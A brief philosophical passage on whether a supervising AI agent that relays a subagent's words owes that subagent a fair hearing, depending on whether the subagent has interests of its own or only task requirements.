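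A supervisor can represent a subagent without knowing whether it has interests of its own, because the Stanford Encyclopedia lists needs and claims, as well as interests, among the things that people represent. But whether the subagent has interests affects who loses when the supervisor represents it badly. If it has only task requirements, attaching its words or letting it correct a summary is worthwhile when this helps the user make a better decision. If it has interests, the supervisor may owe it a fair hearing even when the user gains nothing.
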